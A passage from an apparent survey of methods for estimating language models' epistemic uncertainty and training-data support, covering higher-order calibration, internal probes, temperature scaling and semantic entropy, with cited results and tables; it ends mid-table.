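Two answers determine only the mean and variance of a second-order distribution. Consider the belief that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.28 or 0.72, with equal probability. It has the same mean and variance as Beta(2, 2), and both give two heads in a row a probability of 0.30. They also agree on three heads in a row and first differ at four, where the two-value belief gives 0.140 and Beta(2, 2) gives 0.143.

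*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to k answers per question. Its example is a model that gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. The scans that get this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not. One doctor's opinion per scan gives an even split in both cases. With two opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones.

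A model is higher-order calibrated if the second-order distribution it reports matches the distribution of true probabilities across the cases it groups together. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average within each group, with no assumptions about the data. With k answers per case, we can estimate the first k moments of the distribution, which are the averages of p, p², ..., pᵏ, where p is the true probability. The remaining gap to full higher-order calibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

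They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The average error in estimated aleatoric uncertainty was 0.501 with one label per image, 0.307 with two, 0.158 with five, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with fifty. The two-label error was about the same as that of an ensemble (0.308) and an epistemic neural network (0.307), which use only single labels. One reason is that the estimate uses the entropy of the sampled labels, which can take only two values for a pair because the labels either agree or disagree. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two labels are enough to estimate another measure of uncertainty, 4p(1 − p), when there are two possible outcomes and p is the probability of one of them.

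These results came from adjusting a finished model. The procedure sorts images into groups by the model's first-order prediction, collects several labels for images in each group, and assigns the observed distribution to the whole group. On a set of face photographs with four labels per image, this had an error of 0.139, compared with 0.355 for training on several labels directly. But every case in a group gets the same second-order distribution. If the groups depend only on the first-order prediction, two answers with the same prediction will always seem equally well supported, even if one rests on a single document and the other on fifty. Separating them would require forming the groups from other information about the question or the model.

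Collecting the answers is also difficult. A patient's illness has only one outcome, so no second independent answer exists. The amount of data needed can also grow as the number of possible answers raised to the power k, which is infeasible for free text unless software first groups answers by meaning. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest using a large model to supply many answers for training a smaller one. The spread would then measure how well the small model has learned the large model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

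### A test without new training

Web text does not come with two independent answers to every question. Ahdritz and colleagues, in the earlier paper with the two sentences about the lake Vänern, tried to get similar information from existing language models without further training. For the prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in", one likely next token might be "Sweden". Their in-context learning test gives the model a start-of-document marker, the prompt with "Sweden" added, a second marker, and the prompt again, then measures the entropy of the model's next prediction. It repeats this for each of the most likely tokens and keeps the lowest entropy. If the model lacks knowledge, it should copy the suggested token, and the entropy should fall. If many continuations are good, the suggestion should make little difference.

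They first checked that a transformer can learn to behave like this by training a model with about 100 million parameters on invented questions. The first digit of each question showed whether its answer was fixed or chosen at random each time. When the prompt included a question and an answer to it, the model adopted that answer for fixed questions, even if it was wrong, and ignored it for random ones.

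For real text, they took labels from a larger model of the same family. If the small model was uncertain about a token and the large one was almost certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If both were uncertain, they counted it as aleatoric. They compared only tokens for which the small model's entropy lay in a narrow range, so that its entropy alone would be little help in predicting the label.

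| Small model | Large model | AUROC of the small model's entropy | AUROC of the in-context test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Pythia 70M | Pythia 12B | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The test worked moderately well for LLaMA. It failed for Pythia because the Pythia models copied whatever was in the prompt. The test relied heavily on the markers between documents, and removing them lowered the AUROC for LLaMA 7B from 0.68 to 0.56. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect that Pythia fails because its training text marked document boundaries differently, but they did not establish the cause.

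Some apparent failures may be labeling errors. One test prompt ended partway through the population figure for a sub-district in Yemen. The large model was uncertain too, so the prompt was labeled "aleatoric", but the in-context test contradicted that label. The census gives a single figure, so both models' uncertainty came from a lack of knowledge.

### Why repeated text is not a second answer

When a statement occurs twice in a base model's training text, the same person usually wrote it both times. An author who writes that a chapel door faces west will say so again later on the page, whether or not it is true. A model trained on such pages learns that statements tend to recur, which makes p(y | y) too high. Suppose a model gives a well-documented answer a probability of 0.8, which rises to 0.98 after the answer appears once in the prompt. The formula then returns an effective count of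 0.2 ÷ 0.18 − 1, or about 0.1, as if the model had hardly any evidence.

The opposite error is also possible. A writer who has just named north as a point of the compass will probably name a different one next. If the model has learned this habit, seeing an answer once lowers the probability it gives to the same answer again, and the estimated variance is negative. Using two independent answers to the same question would avoid both errors.

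Markers between documents partly help because they suggest a new author, but separate documents are often copies too, as Metales and colleagues found for news articles. A model that trains on reprints as if they were independent answers will learn that a second report nearly always agrees with the first, so it will react too strongly to the first.

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, generalise these tests to longer answers. The prompt starts with some example questions and answers. The model then answers further questions, and these questions and its answers are added to the prompt. The epistemic uncertainty is how much this lowers the model's own expected error. Error is measured with a similarity score chosen for the task, so differences in wording need not count as errors. If the further question is the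 test question itself, the method is much like the tests of Johnson and Ahdritz. It needs only the model's outputs, and Wang and Holmes used it to decide when collecting more real examples was worth the effort.

The answers the model writes for itself add no information about the world. They can show how far more data would be likely to move its predictions, but this is a good guide to its ignorance only if the model revises its predictions roughly as Bayesian inference would. Wang and Holmes cite experiments with artificial numerical data in which models did so when a few examples were added.

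Other methods exist for large language models. One from 2024, cited in the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, estimates epistemic uncertainty by iterative prompting. Nemani and colleagues' 2025 method trains a student model on a teacher's repeated runs. Neither method trains on pairs of independent human answers, and the largest model in Johnson and colleagues' experiments had 85 million parameters, so it is still uncertain how well training on such pairs would work in a modern assistant.

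### When several models agree on the same mistake

An older approach measures disagreement between models instead of adding an answer. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting points, and the variance of their predictions is the estimate of ignorance. Bayesian methods try to compute the weighted collection of models that the formula for epistemic uncertainty assumes. They start with a prior over all possible settings of the network's weights and update it on the training data. The exact calculation is impossible for large networks, so researchers approximate it, for example by randomly switching off parts of one network and comparing the results.

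Epistemic neural networks, or epinets, approximate a large collection of models with less computation. They attach two small networks to a main one and feed both a random list of numbers. One small network keeps its initial weights and so adds noise to the prediction, and the other learns to cancel that noise. The cancellation works best for the kinds of input most common in training, so predictions that still vary with the random numbers indicate unfamiliar inputs. This variation resembles a count of training examples more than the other methods' signals do. But most tests of epinets have used networks with 100 million parameters or fewer.

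All these methods can miss an error that the models share. If every network in an ensemble cannot distinguish a two-headed coin from a two-tailed one, each will predict 0.5 for both, so they will agree perfectly. More training data will not reveal the problem. Johnson and colleagues showed this with a simple curve with both slow and rapid variation. After training on a great many examples, the networks in an ensemble agreed closely on a prediction that was wrong where the curve varied rapidly. A Bayesian method whose prior excluded such rapid variation made the same mistake.

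Johnson and colleagues also compared the methods on CIFAR-10H and on a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the middle of each image. In the table, the estimated variance should match the actual squared error.

| Method | Estimated, ordinary images | Actual | Estimated, harder version | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
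| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Same network type, trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its disagreement did not change. Training on pairs gave almost exactly the right variance on both versions. These results are averages over all images, but the paired method was also the most accurate when Johnson and colleagues compared images with similar estimates.

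In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) uses a formula from earlier work that divides epistemic uncertainty into variance, the disagreement between models, and bias, the distance between their average prediction and the truth. An ensemble measures only the variance, which was about a tenth of the total error in the harder image test.

### What the spread measures

The variance from paired answers measures how much the true probabilities vary across cases that the model cannot tell apart. Its relationship to the number of documents depends on what counts as a second answer.

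Suppose first that the answers come from experts who are always right, and that the question has only one correct answer, such as a person's birthday. A second expert would always repeat the first one's answer, so p(y | y) is 1 and the variance is p × (1 − p). The effective count is then zero, whatever probability the model gives the answer. If a model gives one birthday 0.9 after reading a single document and another 0.9 after reading fifty, both get a count of zero. The method can still remove the effect of varied wording, as it did with the digits of pi, but that leaves only the first-order probability that the answer is true.

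The second answer could instead be a report from another independent source that may be wrong. The model then has to predict what the next source will say. If a question has two possible answers and each source is right 80% of the time, the next source will agree with the first report with probability 0.68. This probability rises to 0.765 after two matching reports, 0.791 after three and 0.798 after four. The effective counts after one, two and three reports are therefore about 2.8, 8 and 29.

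These counts grow much faster than the number of sources. After three matching reports, the answer is almost settled, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether the next source will make a mistake, which another report does little to change. Starting from a uniform prior, a coin of unknown bias would need about 27 throws to give a prediction as stable as the one from these three reports. An effective count therefore measures stability in coin throws, and converting it into a number of sources requires knowing how reliable the sources are.

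A prediction can also be stable because the model has learned a rule. A model that has learned to add will not change its prediction for 4,817 + 2,906 after seeing the sum once, so the effective count will be high although no document contains the answer. This is an advantage over counting documents. But if the second answers come from ordinary web pages, the popular claim that people use only 10% of their brains may also have a high effective count, because one more page repeating it would barely change the model's prediction. And if every network in an ensemble has memorised the one page about the chapel, the networks will not disagree about the door.

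Such measures are also easy to test in the wrong way. Hoarau calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all cases given the same second-order distribution, the outcome's frequency equals the distribution's mean. For such a model, the spread adds no information about the outcome once the mean is known. For example, answers with a mean probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, whether the distribution is wide or narrow.

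This criterion can detect a model whose probabilities are wrong when its spread is large, but it cannot show whether the spread is the right size. A model passes whether it outputs Beta(2, 2) or Beta(501, 501) for every fair coin. The usual test of an uncertainty score, how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, is therefore a poor test of whether the score measures support. A correct measure of support would add nothing to a probability already calibrated in this sense, so a score that improves error detection may only be correcting poor probabilities. Testing the spread requires a second independent answer to the same question, or training data whose sources the researchers control.

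## Traces of training frequency inside the network

The methods above estimate a model's ignorance from its predictions. Researchers have also found traces of training frequency inside the network, both in its weights and in its activations, which are the values each layer computes as the network processes a text. But most of these traces reflect how common a word or name is, not how many documents support a particular fact.

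### How accuracy rises with exposure

A model's accuracy on a question is one trace of how often the relevant facts appeared in its training data. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer trivia questions more accurately when more training documents mention both the subject of the question and the answer. Mallen and colleagues found a similar pattern for popular subjects, measuring popularity by visits to Wikipedia pages.

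Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, measured how much each additional mention of a fact helps a model recall it. They trained eight small models, with 172 to 432 million parameters, on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and counted the sentences that name both the subject and the object of each fact in a test. For each fact, the test has one statement per possible answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Berlin", and a model is right if it gives the true statement the highest probability. The models answered 26–33% of the questions correctly when fewer than 1,024 sentences matched, and 79–89% when at least 1,024 did.

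They also fitted a curve to the results. For a fact with x matching sentences,

chance of a right answer = 1 − 0.88 ÷ (1 + x)^α

where α shows how fast a model learns from repeated mentions. It ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. At 0.120, the value for a Llama-type model with 360 million parameters, the curve gives 12% with no matching sentences, 19% with one, 34% with 10, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. The first mention adds 7 percentage points, and the 1,001st adds about 0.005. The 12% at zero probably comes from educated guesses and from mentions that the software missed. The curve fits common facts poorly, because this model got 85% of them right, a level that the curve reaches only at about 3 million sentences.

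A right answer is weak evidence that a fact was common in training. The accuracies imply that only about 3% of the facts in the test had 1,024 or more matching sentences, so over 90% of the Llama model's right answers were about facts with fewer matches. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, but a user cannot tell which.

### Linear formulas for common relations

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for frequency in the way a network computes its answers. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", it starts from a list of numbers, s, that represents "Miles Davis" at a middle layer. It ends with another list, o, at the last layer, from which it predicts the next word. The computation between them passes through many layers and is not linear. But Hernandez and colleagues had found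 that for some relations, a single linear formula approximates it for nearly every subject:

o ≈ W × s + b

W is a table of how much each number in o changes when a number in s changes slightly. Merullo and colleagues averaged it over eight examples of each relation, such as eight musicians and their instruments, and rescaled it because the plain average has too weak an effect. The list b is the average of what W leaves unexplained.

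Two scores measure how well the formula works. Faithfulness is how often the formula predicts the same word as the model. Causality is how often researchers can use the formula to edit a subject's numbers so that the model gives another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Merullo and colleagues mostly relied on causality, because faithfulness can be high when a model predicts the same word for every subject, as models often do early in training.

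They compared these scores with counts from the training data. They could reconstruct the exact batches of text that OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, was trained on. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for roughly 10,000 subjects and objects, which took 900 processors about a day. They counted a fact's subject and object as co-occurring if both appeared in the same training sequence. For GPT-J, another open model, they counted co-occurrences in whole documents.

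A relation's causality score correlated more strongly with the average number of co-occurrences of its subjects and objects (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once co-occurrences passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, these thresholds held throughout training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. OLMo-1B, the smallest model, needed the most co-occurrences, but three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on size.

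The thresholds apply to whole relations, so they provide little information about single facts. For example, a relation with 50 pairs averages 1,000 co-occurrences if one pair has about 50,000 and the others have almost none. The causality score also cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot distinguish an average of 5,000 from an average of 5 million. A model can also state facts correctly without having a good formula for them. After five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the causality score was only 44% and stars co-occurred with their constellations about 21 times on average.

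### Predicting counts from the network

Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate how often individual terms appeared in the training data. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on measurements from OLMo-7B, and tested it on relations the forest had not been trained on. One version used only the log-probability of the correct answer and the model's accuracy. A second version added faithfulness, causality and two related scores. They counted a prediction as successful if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

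The predictor that used the formula scores estimated how often the object of a fact occurs in the training data with a success rate of about 70%. Its estimates were off by a factor of about 8 on average (an error of 2.1 in natural logarithms). Without the scores, the predictor was off by a factor of about 67, and its success rate was only slightly above that of simple guesses. This fits the argument that likelihood training preserves proportions in the output probabilities but not counts. The network's internal computation still retains some information about counts, even though the loss does not require it.

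An object's frequency, however, does not measure how much of the training data supports a fact that includes it. For the fact that Menangle Park is in Australia, the regression estimated that "Australia" occurs 2,986,989 times in GPT-J's training data, which is close to the true count of 3,582,602. But this estimate shows only that "Australia" is a common word, and a model could have learned where Menangle Park is from a single page.

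The count that best reflects a fact's support in the training data is the number of times its subject and object occur together. The formula scores helped much less in predicting this count, reducing the average error only from a factor of 10 to a factor of about 7. The table shows the success rates for a regression fitted on one model and used to predict counts for the other.

| Method | Object count, GPT-J | Object count, OLMo | Co-occurrence, GPT-J | Co-occurrence, OLMo |
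|---|---|---|---|---|
| With formula scores | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Log-probability and accuracy only | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Always guessing the average | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

The margins of error are between 7 and 17 percentage points. For co-occurrence in OLMo, the formula's scores beat a constant guess by one point. The gain is larger for GPT-J, but Merullo and colleagues conclude that the method is barely better than a constant guess for co-occurrence. One reason may be that most co-occurrence counts are close to the average, so the average is a good guess.

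Some of the regression's errors were very large. For the fact that the star Arcturus is in the constellation Boötes, it estimated that "Boötes" occurs 974,550 times, which is 346 times the true count of 2,817. Its estimates for the same term also varied with the subject of the fact. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times, but the regression estimated 5,826 when the subject was her son Prince William and 131 when it was his brother Harry, which is too low by a factor of 207.

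The method also needs the log-probability of the correct answer, which someone checking a doubtful answer does not have. They could use the log-probability of the model's own answer instead, but Merullo and colleagues did not test that.

### Predicting what a larger model would know

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's activations. Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes for the same purpose as their in-context learning test, to predict from a small model when a larger one will be confident. For tokens about which the small model was uncertain, the probe used activations from one of the small model's middle layers to predict whether the large model would be almost certain, with an entropy below about 0.2, or about as uncertain as the small one.

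Linear probes for LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B reached an AUROC above 0.9 on Wikipedia articles. Probes trained only on Wikipedia still reached more than 0.8 on code. Both results are better than those of the in-context learning test, although that test needs no labelled examples.

Ahdritz and colleagues took several precautions against shortcuts. They trained separate probes for narrow ranges of the small model's entropy, such as 2 to 3, so that its entropy alone revealed little about the large model's. They made each preceding token equally common in both classes, because some tokens, such as full stops, usually come before uncertain predictions. The articles were newer than the models' training data, so the large model could not have memorised them.

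The task was still easier than it would be in practice, because they left out tokens for which the large model's entropy fell between the two classes. Some labels are also wrong because the large model lacks the relevant knowledge, as with the sub-district in Yemen.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would not measure how much training data supports an output. The models in each family share their training data, so when only the larger one is confident, it may have learned more from the same documents or made better use of the context. The probe could therefore give the same result for a fact that only the large model memorised from a single page and a fact that the small model learned badly from a thousand pages.

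### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model's activations also show whether a name appeared in its training data. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose training corpus is public. They took about 4,500 facts about people, companies and products and made second versions with invented names, such as other Australian-sounding names for the cyclist Allan Peiper. In a sample checked against the corpus, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the kind of fact, and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times.

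A linear probe on the activations at the last token of each name separated real names from invented ones. Its AUROC was above 0.9 for models with more than 2 billion parameters, and it worked best on layers just before the middle of the network. The activations therefore carry information about the training data, but it is coarse. The probe learned to distinguish names with hundreds of mentions from names with almost none, which does not show that it could distinguish one mention from fifty.

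In some assistants, this type of signal affects whether the model answers. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues described internal features that respond to known or unknown entities. In 2025, Anthropic studied circuits, which are groups of features that work together, in one of its models. According to the summary in Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026), a circuit that leads to the answer "I don't know" is on by default, and a signal for familiar names switches it off.

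The signal responds to how often a name appears in the training data, so it can go wrong when the name is common but the data gives little support for the requested fact. A local politician's name may appear in thousands of news articles, none of which gives her birthday. If someone asks for it, the familiar name can suppress the answer "I don't know", and the model then makes up a plausible date. The regression's estimate for "Australia" has a similar limitation, since it gives little information about Menangle Park.

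Familiarity can also make errors harder to detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish false answers that draw on the model's knowledge of the subject from those that do not. For example, a model that associates Darwin with Cambridge, where he studied, might say he was born there instead of in Shrewsbury. The internal states behind such errors largely overlap with those behind correct answers, and standard detectors fail on them. False answers that do not draw on such knowledge form separate clusters, which detectors find reliably. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. A probe that seems to detect errors may therefore be detecting unfamiliar subjects.

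### Training on fabricated answers

Researchers can study these traces more directly if they write the training data themselves. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this with the 81 sums of two single-digit numbers. The software first trains a small language model on the correct sums. It then trains a copy on one fixed false answer for each sum, such as 29 for 3 + 4, and measures the probability of every answer from 2 to 36.

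A later stage retrains the model on the correct answers to 57 of the sums and tests it on the other 24. If the model gets those right too, it has relearned addition, not just the 57 answers. The software also trains copies of the model on false rules, such as always adding 18 to the sum, and compares them with copies trained on random errors of similar size.

The manual leaves results to other studies, but it includes the record of one Pythia-410M run to show the format. The model trained on each answer 200 times. In the last of ten passes, its average loss was 0.00003 on the correct sums and 0.00001 on the fabricated ones, which both correspond to a probability above 0.9999 per token. The model therefore assigned the false sums at least as high a probability as it had assigned the true ones, even though it had learned the true ones just before.

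The same record also compares regular and random errors. In the first pass, the average loss was 0.80 for answers that were always 18 too high, and 1.43 for answers that were too high by a random amount from 1 to 18. In the last pass, both losses were about 0.00001 or less. Regularity affected how fast the model learned the answers but barely affected its final probabilities. This was a single run with one small model, and Marques and colleagues draw no conclusions from it. It does fit the earlier result that counts affect the slope of the loss but not its minimum.

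The experiment with Qwen3-8B and 40 false facts showed that repeated training on a falsehood does not always produce such certainty. But the toolkit's measurement is very different from that experiment's, because the toolkit scores the exact text that the model trained on. A probability of 0.9999 from the toolkit shows that the model reproduces an answer, but doesn't show that the model would reason from it.

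The toolkit uses the same number of copies for every answer in a run. Researchers would have to vary that number to test for evidential support, and the toolkit's method of building training data also works with other numbers of copies. They could include one false sum 10 times and another 500 times, train until the model gives both the same probability, and then check whether a probe can identify which was more common. Wang did not run this test on the *Moby-Dick* model, but trained an extra output on the counts instead. A successful probe would measure only how often each sum appeared in training, not how many independent sources supported it.

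### Decoding a signal, using it and reporting it

Researchers may be able to decode information from a network's activations even if the model does not use it. A probe learns from labelled examples which combination of activations to read, but the network's later layers may never use that combination. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This test does not show whether the model can describe the signal in words.

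Srinivas and colleagues compared what their probes could decode with what the models wrote. They took their standard from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say as much as is useful but only what they have grounds for. Someone unsure where Peiper was born might say "Australia" instead of "Victoria". The models had information that could support such a choice, because a second probe could predict whether the next answer would be specific or general. Yet the two models they examined most closely, with 1.4 and 12 billion parameters, mostly gave specific answers for both real and invented names, even though no specific birthplace can be correct for an invented person.

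They also found that the smallest models gave higher probabilities to true but vague continuations, such as "his hometown", than to specific ones. The larger models favored the specific continuations, even when these were wrong, and did so more strongly when the prompt contained more information about the person.

Pythia models are base models, which helps explain these results. An author who writes that someone "was born in" usually goes on to name the place, so a specific guess is a reasonable prediction of the text even if the person's name is unfamiliar. Comparing probabilities also puts vague answers at a disadvantage, because their probability is split among many phrasings, of which "his hometown" is only one. The experiment shows that predicting text does not by itself teach a model to be cautious about unfamiliar names, but it leaves open whether an assistant can learn that caution.

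Evidence suggests that some assistants use an internal signal of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model on 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. The models had to choose an answer in the first round but could decline in the second, when the prompt warned them that some questions might have no correct answer. A model's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would decline in the second. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the alternatives, which included the question's topic and the availability of relevant reference text.

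Kumaran and colleagues then changed the activations directly. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to declining, and 25 on which this preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers then calculated the average difference between the groups' activations. Adding this difference while Gemma processed other questions lowered its rate of declining to as little as 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to as much as 66.5%.

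This is strong evidence that the signal affects behaviour, but it is less clear what the signal represents. The groups differed by design in the probability of declining, so the change may have acted partly on a tendency to decline rather than on confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute most of the effect to confidence shifting between the four answers and the option to decline, but this does not settle whether the change acted on confidence or on that tendency.

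These results probably differ from Pythia's because Kumaran and colleagues tested assistants instead of base models and explicitly offered them the option not to answer. Even with that option, Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the questions, so they left it out of the analysis. The signal was also confidence in an answer, not the amount of evidence for it.

Kumaran and colleagues found that both a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence captured only part of the information in its activations just before the answer. Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it helped to predict when a model would decline to answer.

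*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers and found that they stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36. Reversing the scores would give 0.64 to 0.72, so stated confidence did contain some information about correctness, but a user who relied on it would trust the wrong answers more.

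*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compares methods of detecting confabulations, which are answers that a model makes up. Among methods based on uncertainty, those that read internal states worked best, and those that relied on the model's words worked worst, because a made-up answer usually contains no expression of doubt. Developers can train models to report their confidence, but *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) found that on subjects far from the training questions, these reports mostly track how consistent a model's answers are.

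## Confidence scores calibrated against correct answers

Researchers can score a trained model's confidence without retraining it or looking at its training data. They adjust its probabilities, ask it whether its answer is true, or compare several of its answers to the same question. They then judge the scores by whether high-scoring answers are correct. This test doesn't consider how many training documents support an answer.

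### Temperature scaling

The simplest adjustment changes the temperature that divides the logits. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that large networks were often more confident than accurate, although an older, smaller design was well calibrated. One reason is that even after a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. In one of their runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images got worse. On most datasets, choosing a single temperature after training corrected much of the overconfidence.

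Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the logit of its choice is always 3 higher than the other answer's. Softmax turns this gap into a probability of 0.95, but only 80% of the model's choices are right on validation questions with known answers. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.16 minimizes the log loss on these questions, and it shrinks the gap to 1.39 and the probability to 0.80.

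In real models the gap varies, and engineers pick the temperature with the lowest average loss. If three answers have logits of 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 2 changes their probabilities from 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order stays the same, so the adjustment cannot reduce accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. But two answers with the same logits get the same adjusted probability, even if the training data behind them differs.

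### When the mix of questions changes

Guo and colleagues assume that the validation questions come from the same distribution as the later ones. This assumption matters in the earlier example, where a model gives every answer the same probability but gets 90% of common facts and 50% of rare facts right. If the original probability was 0.95 and engineers fitted a temperature to equal numbers of common and rare facts, the adjusted probability would be 0.70, which is correct for that mix.

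If 90% of users' questions are about rare facts, only 54% of the answers will be right, so the model will be overconfident by 16 points. If 90% are about common facts, 86% will be right and the model will be underconfident by 16 points. These errors come from the change in the mix of questions, since the model's accuracy on each kind stays the same. A separate temperature for each group would solve the problem, but the engineers would have to know which questions are about rare facts, which is part of the information a support signal should provide.

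The calibration of base models has the same limit. Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration relative to a particular set of questions. To apply their theory to a trivia test, they have to assume that training left no easy way to improve the model on that test, not just on the training text as a whole.

Classifiers trained to detect errors have a related weakness. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained one to predict from a model's final activations whether its answer was right. The classifier did worse on datasets it had not been trained on.

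### Answer probabilities and rewordings

The probability a model assigns to an answer can serve as a confidence score. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested such scores on 7,731 facts and 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters. As in the test Christoph and colleagues used, each fact came with a list of possible answers, each in its own sentence. A softmax over the sentences' log-probabilities gave each answer a confidence score.

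Most models were overconfident when they saw only one wording. Kissling and colleagues got better results from the margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities, and usually better still from an average over five wordings. A wording counts as zero in this average if it led the model to a different answer. For example, if a model gives an answer 0.9 in four wordings and prefers another answer in the fifth, the average is 0.72. The table shows the calibration error of each score, computed using bins with equal numbers of answers.

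| Model | One wording | Margin | Average of five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 0.395 | 0.235 | 0.125 |

Simply counting how many of the five wordings led to the same answer worked much worse. For the smallest OPT model, confidence based on this count had a Brier score of 0.273, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would have got.

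The averages may look better than they would in practice. When different wordings led to different answers, Kissling and colleagues kept the answer with the lowest confidence, whereas a user would probably take the most common one. Their rule selects many wrong answers with low confidence, which easily get good scores.

Confidence also depended on the length of the list of answer options. Adding wrong options lowered both average confidence and accuracy, but at different rates, and the larger models' calibration error did not settle until the list had about 15 to 20 options. The amount of training data behind a fact is the same whether the list has 5 options or 60, so this confidence cannot measure it.

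### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. Software samples several answers, puts them in a new prompt with the answer to be checked, and asks the model whether that answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token "True". This avoids the penalty for long answers, because the score depends on only one token.

P(True) is still a first-order probability, but of a verdict on an answer instead of the answer itself. A model trained on pages claiming that people use only 10% of their brains may both repeat the claim and judge it true. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, P(True) separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.698, hardly better than the 0.691 for ordinary entropy. It did improve with model size, so these results from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters may understate how well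 it works in larger ones.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Sampling several answers and taking the share of the most common meaning ignores how the remaining answers are distributed. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*, uses the whole distribution. Software samples answers to a question, groups them by meaning, and computes

semantic entropy = − sum over meanings of p(meaning) × log p(meaning)

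Here p(meaning) can be the share of samples in a group, or the total probability of the different texts in it. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller language model to judge this, and it was correct about 93% of the time on trivia questions and 96% on questions about a passage.

Suppose a model answers the question "Where was Charles Darwin born?" ten times. It writes "Shrewsbury" three times, "He was born in Shrewsbury" twice, "It was Shrewsbury" once, "Cambridge" three times and "London" once. The entropy of the five different texts is 2.17 bits. Grouping the texts by meaning leaves three answers with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which give a semantic entropy of 1.30 bits.

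Farquhar and colleagues tested the method with ten samples per question on 30 combinations of models and datasets. The method's average AUROC was 0.790, about 0.1 higher than that of ordinary entropy, P(True) or the trained classifier. It is meant to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, when asked which protein a cancer drug targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a similar wrong one.

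The software can group answers incorrectly. In one case, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, so the model seemed uncertain about the date even though its answers agreed.

Two other failures can occur even if the grouping is perfect. The table shows ten invented samples for each of five questions.

| Question | Ten samples | Largest share | Semantic entropy | Is the model ignorant? |
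|---|---|---|---|---|
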